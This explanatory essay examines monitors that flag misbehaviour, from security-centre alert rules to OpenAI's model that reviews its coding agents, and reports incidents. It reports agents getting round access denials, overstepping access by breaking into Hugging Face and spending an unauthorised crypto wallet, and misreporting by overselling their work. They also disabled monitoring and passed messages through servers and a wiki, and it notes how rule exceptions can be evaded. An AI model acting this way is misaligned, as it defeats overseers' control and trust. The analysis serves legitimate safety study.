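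Some of the gains may have nothing to do with wrongdoing. In another test, the models had to spot reasoning in which a model secretly worked on a second problem, and training on film reviews helped surprisingly well. Martin and Roger trace this partly to the untrained model's badly calibrated scores. Sticking also fits this reading, since a model that had learned what makes behaviour suspicious should be able to ignore suspiciousness when asked about nationality.

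The best argument for learned suspicion is that the training and the test had little in common. In training, a person asks for help with hacking, while in the test an agent edits files and runs commands. The two share few words or actions, but in both, someone may be hiding harm behind something ordinary. It is hard to see what surface pattern would carry over from one to the other.

Martin and Roger's experiment, which trained a model without giving it the correct answers, supports the same conclusion. They had the model label the records after reasoning about them, trained it to give those labels immediately, and repeated the process five times. The resulting model was nearly as good as one trained on the true labels. Nobody had given it new examples of what wrongdoing looks like, so it must have used an ability it already had.

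That last result suggests a position between the two readings. General models have learned a great deal from text about deception, theft and cheating, and both further training and good instructions may mainly get them to apply this knowledge. That would explain why Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the history trick as soon as it had a description, and why a small model improved on kinds of gaming that were not in its training. It would also mean that monitors fail when they lack the relevant idea. People often fail for the same reason, as Wash's interviews about phishing showed.

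What a monitor is asked to judge can greatly affect which misbehaviour it detects. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on harmful aims that came either from the user or from text the agent read while working. A monitor that judged the intent behind the conversation had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for harmful users, but only 0.52, about chance, for harmful text. When the same model judged the agent's latest action, it scored 0.95 for harmful users and 0.99 for harmful text. In the harmful-text tests, the innocent runs contained the same text, but the agent ignored it. The harmful and innocent runs therefore differed only in the agent's actions, so asking about actions worked even though the question didn't mention this threat.

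The same experiments show that these monitors are far from being able to revise a suspicion. The researchers created runs in which the agent refused a harmful request at the point where it would otherwise have started to help. On most models, monitors that judged actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs, even though their thresholds were meant to flag at most 10% of innocent ones. When judging the whole conversation, nearly every model scored the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. The monitor's job was to judge the agent, and a refusal is about the clearest evidence of innocence an agent can give, although a reviewer might still want to know about a user who makes such requests.

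Many flags on harmful runs also came early, often at preparatory steps. When the user was harmful, even the best monitor raised its first alarm between the first harmful step and the completion of the user's aim in only half of the runs. Pramod and colleagues count early flags as errors, because stopping an agent before it has done anything wrong is disruptive. That is right if a flag halts the work automatically, as when the bank's software freezes an account. If a flag only sends the run to a reviewer, an early flag may be the most useful kind, provided that reviewers don't also get one for every agent that prepares something similar for an honest reason.

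## Monitors in daily use at security centres and an AI company

Analysts in security operations centres (SOCs) review flags all day, most of them produced by rules. Their experience shows what happens to rules once they are in use.

### What analysts count as a false positive

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Only two of the 20 used tools based on machine learning. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

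In the interviews, analysts used the term "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, nothing relevant to security has happened. In a benign trigger, the rule matches exactly what its author intended, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, one rule reports outdated versions of Java, which are a real weakness but which many companies run anyway. Some cases fall in between. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

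False alarms and benign triggers both take up a reviewer's time and lower precision. A better rule can prevent a false alarm, but recognising a benign trigger requires knowing the circumstances. One team saw a surge in a normally rare type of network traffic that the network engineers couldn't explain. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling the team.

The analysts believed that benign triggers made up most of their false positives. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from a centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of those alerts, and real attacks made up 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day. Yang, Iyer and Wang studied 115 million alerts that one centre received over four years, during which it had 11 known successful attacks. That is about ten million alerts per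 successful attack, although failed attacks also raise alerts.

Fear of missing something adds to the load. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts who monitor other companies' networks are afraid not to pass an alarm on to the customer, like the anti-money-laundering staff who report doubtful payments to be safe. But people also learn to ignore alarms, as Axelsson feared. In 2013 a detector at the American retailer Target flagged the software thieves were using to steal customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

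### Exceptions that nobody removes

When a rule raises too many alarms, analysts usually add an exception. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of such changes in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. One of its rules raises an alert when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks, such as those of the antivirus program Windows Defender. Every Defender upgrade removed and restored its tasks, which set off the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer exempted all accounts that belong to machines rather than people. That stopped the false alarms, but the rule will now miss an intruder who deletes the tasks through a machine account.

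Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program to find such changes. In a check against hand labelling, 83% of the changes it identified were real exceptions, and it found 91% of those that existed. Over the nine years, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. 86% of the rules whose exceptions ever changed ended up covering less than they did at the start. An estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions to a rule lasted about as long when it was the only one in the collection for a particular attack technique.

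Silencing a noisy rule is someone's job, but nobody is assigned to check later whether the exception is still needed. Removing an exception safely also means finding out why it was added, whether that reason still holds, and what now depends on the exception.

An old exception may still be correct. It is more worrying that a program with no special privileges could meet 64% of the exceptions based on a file's name or location. An attacker would only have to choose the right file name, which they can find by reading the collection. The study doesn't cover exceptions that companies add privately to their own rules, so we don't know whether those last as long.

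An exception records an innocent explanation once and applies it to every later case, whereas the analyst who phoned the landscaping firm's owner would have to ask again about the next odd payment.

### An AI assistant at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that investigates each alert afresh. Two of the researchers worked as junior analysts in a large university's security operations centre for about 14 months. They saw that analysts spent much of their time copying values from one system to another, and built the assistant to do that part of the job.

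When an alert arrives, the assistant looks up the reputation of the outside address, searches the logs for the university computer that contacted it, and identifies the device and its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read records but not change them, and an analyst decides how to close the ticket, the SOC's record of the alert. The assistant mostly used GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model running on a machine inside the SOC.

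Other experienced analysts could use the system during the last four months. They rarely did until the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The analysts knew that a model can invent text, and one had insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. In the last four weeks for which the researchers report usage, the analysts used it on 48% of their tickets.

The researchers examined 108 tickets, 100 of which came from three analysts. Analysts used some or all of the assistant's text in 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). The table compares the verdicts, with some cells calculated from the study's totals.

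| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

When analysts changed a verdict, they made it more innocent in 34 of 36 cases. They also deleted the assistant's recommended action in 34 tickets, usually keeping its account of the evidence. In two of those tickets, someone had already taken the action.

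Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule, which flags connections to a Cloudflare tunnel. A tunnel makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. An intruder can use one to get back in, but students at this university often set them up.

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned well enough but lacked a local base rate. The analysts knew how common tunnels were among students, but none of the assistant's tools provided that information. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five intruders and five employees with innocent reasons open tunnels at a company each year. Half of the company's tunnel alerts are real. If five intruders and 995 students open tunnels at a university, only 0.5% of the alerts are real, although each one looks the same as an alert at the company.

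This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the analysts were right. An intruder who opened a tunnel on the university's network would set off the same alert, and an analyst used to students' tunnels would probably close the alert. Even a probability of 0.5% can justify a quick check, since the bank had reason to phone a customer when the probability was 0.2%.

Software could learn some of this local knowledge by counting how analysts closed earlier alerts from the same rule. Analysts could also tell the model that tunnels are normal here, and they had written their own instructions for 55 of the 108 tickets. But an instruction like that would be another exception, and could stay in force long after tunnels stopped being normal.

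The study can't show how accurate the assistant was. Analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked those they expected it to handle well. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges, because they read the assistant's reasoning before deciding. The analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, but nobody investigated the tickets again to check whether the assistant was right every time or the analysts had missed the same attacks it did.

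In the seven outright disagreements, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The researchers count only one as a clear mistake by the assistant. That alert included a link to background reading about a known piece of malicious software, and the assistant wrongly reported that the software was on the university's computer. The researchers consider the other six debatable. In four of those, the traffic matched a signature for malicious software, but the firewall had already blocked it.

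On another ticket, the model invented a web address that fitted the pattern in the alert. The analyst found out only by asking where the address had come from. On 91 of the 108 tickets, analysts sent no message after the opening request, so a similar invention could easily have gone unnoticed elsewhere.

The three main users estimated that the assistant saved them 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, but nobody measured how long tickets took them without it.

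### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

OpenAI monitors far more activity with far fewer alerts. The company announced in March 2026 that a language model was reviewing the work of its internal coding agents, according to IT Brief's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). These agents can access some company systems and may read, or even try to change, the code for the safeguards that restrict them.

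The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model, rather than on a weaker model chosen for trusted monitoring. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it reads the whole conversation, the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), and every tool call and result. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and assigns a category and a severity level. People review the cases that look suspicious. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored, mainly in unusual or local set-ups.

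In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and built a command in small pieces so that no single step would look wrong, before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged these workarounds. After it rewrote them, such incidents became less common but did not stop.

Over five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

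A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read. The published account gives no false-positive rate, but the totals limit how high it could be. If there were at least 20 million sessions, at most one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert, so even if every alert was false, the false-positive rate at that level was at most about 0.005%. This bound excludes any less severe flags, and it doesn't show what share of the alerts were correct or how much the monitor missed.

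OpenAI now monitors customers' agents too. Its documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. It adds that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. The system can also stop a conversation, so a false alarm may interrupt a customer's work before anyone reviews the flag.

### A low bar, and the reply

OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. More importantly here, it said the monitor had flagged others that people would probably have missed.

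A commenter objected that matching employees' reports is too easy a test. Employees report what they happen to notice, so matching their reports is little evidence that a monitor would catch attacks designed to escape detection. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitor replied that the model would have to come up with such an attack itself, and that a monitor should see it planning because current models reason in readable text and seem unable to control what they write there. The researcher added that testing the monitor against models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority.

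Another commenter asked whether a scheming model would report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern but said it made sense for now to use the most powerful models as monitors. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, checked each session.

The reply depends on models' reasoning staying readable. OpenAI found that the reasoning of Astra, a later model, reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's, according to Fortune (2026).

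IT Brief later reported that OpenAI had halted a limited internal rollout of a model built to work for long periods, because it kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models tended to stop. The company rebuilt parts of its monitoring system before restoring limited access.

### Who noticed the incidents first

OpenAI summarises one incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. On May 12, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note for others on Artifactory, a server that supplied software to the agents. Agents came to use the server as a message board, and by May 26 one had used it to reach the internet.

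In late May, an internal team saw one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. A security monitoring tool did not raise an alert until June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test could continue.

On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, but by July 8 the agents had a new message board. Within days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised another alert on July 19 about unusual use of login credentials, and the next day staff connected it to the intrusion.

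Both people and software noticed that something was odd. Staff also investigated in June, but they did not see how serious the matter was. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board that the internal team had seen in May. More detections might not have helped unless somebody had put the separate observations together.

The agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." This supports the researcher's point that a monitor reading such text could catch misbehaviour. But according to OpenAI's account, the company had to investigate gaps in safeguard coverage during internal tests, so a capable monitor may not have been reading that text at the time.

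In a separate case, agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers and used it as a message board. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the web for signs of misbehaving agents. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* treats this as a failure of automated monitoring. But it also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks before it became public. The article doesn't say how they learned, so it is unclear who or what noticed first.

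By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four incidents it added that week all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In one of them, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had found online and had no permission to use, which OpenAI discovered about three months later.

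CTech, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and outside experts were going through old logs to reconstruct earlier events. It is unclear whether a person or a model first spotted each case. Forlini describes an agent that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag this.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and test traffic. Some of the late discoveries may therefore reflect gaps in coverage.

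METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of incidents from several sources. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, it says that routine monitoring could have caught all the cases it counts, because no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. The people who made that judgement were reviewing recorded evidence and already knew that something had gone wrong. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

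The disclosed cases are not a representative sample. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, so the company can leave incidents out.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

Incident reports don't show how common misbehaviour is. In August 2026, a research group published a measurement of two kinds of misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from its own work. The first was overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and the second was monitor evasion, where an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

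One agent had finished a software change, but the project's settings required a reviewer's approval before anyone could merge it into the main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged the change and then put the requirement back. It had told the user only that the automated tests had passed and that it was merging.

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the public sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8%. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into live use.

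Claude Opus 5 made the judgements, following detailed written criteria. The researchers had another model draft the criteria from a description and examples, then revised them by hand. They tried the criteria on 100 random sessions, read a selection of the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set that people had labelled. For each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best argument that no misbehaviour had occurred and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the criteria again.

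False alarms can badly distort a measurement of something this rare. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions, false alarms would account for about half of the 1.9%. The researchers therefore looked mainly for false alarms among severe cases. Their checks were much less suited to finding misses, because only the small hand-labelled set and the random trial sessions could have revealed them.

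The judge probably missed some cases, because omissions are hard to spot. To catch an agent that called its work ready without running a required review, the judge has to confirm that the review appears nowhere in the session. The record may also not show how much a skipped test mattered.

The 1.9% figure is also a poor guide to other settings. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because they had set explicit review rules that agents could break. Many other sessions contained no check to evade.

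If 1.9% of OpenAI's 20 million sessions had contained severe evasion, there would have been 380,000 cases, but the monitor raised only about 1,000 moderate alerts. OpenAI's agents may have behaved better or had fewer checks to evade, the company may have set a higher threshold for alerts, or the monitor may have missed many cases. The two totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

If misbehaviour really is this common, false alarms are less of a problem than in intrusion detection. At a base rate of 2%, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 65%, compared with 0.9% at the company with ten intruder sessions a day.

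### Why missed cases are hard to count

The cases a monitor misses are among millions of sessions that nobody reads. According to IT Brief, OpenAI said in March that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real traffic.

Comparing two monitors can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 40 real cases and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second found half of the first monitor's cases, so it may find half of all cases. Its 30 cases would then imply a total of 60. Together the monitors found 50, leaving about ten that both missed. This calculation assumes that a case one monitor misses is no harder than average for the other. If both tend to miss the same cases, the true number of misses is higher.

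OpenAI's monitor caught every case that employees had reported, so the same method would suggest that it missed nothing. But employees are more likely to notice blatant misbehaviour, which is also easier for a monitor to catch. A small number of reports would also make the result weaker evidence. If there were only 20, a monitor that caught 86% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

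When testers stage misbehaviour, they know how many cases there are and can measure what share a monitor catches. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but the company said the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

Developers can also find misses in old logs once they know what to look for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's detection of the behaviour involved, then used the monitor to review records of earlier training. It found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and sent one another unauthorised messages during a training run that helped produce the main model in the incident. OpenAI had tuned the monitor to these kinds of misbehaviour, so the review cannot show how many unfamiliar kinds the monitor would still miss.
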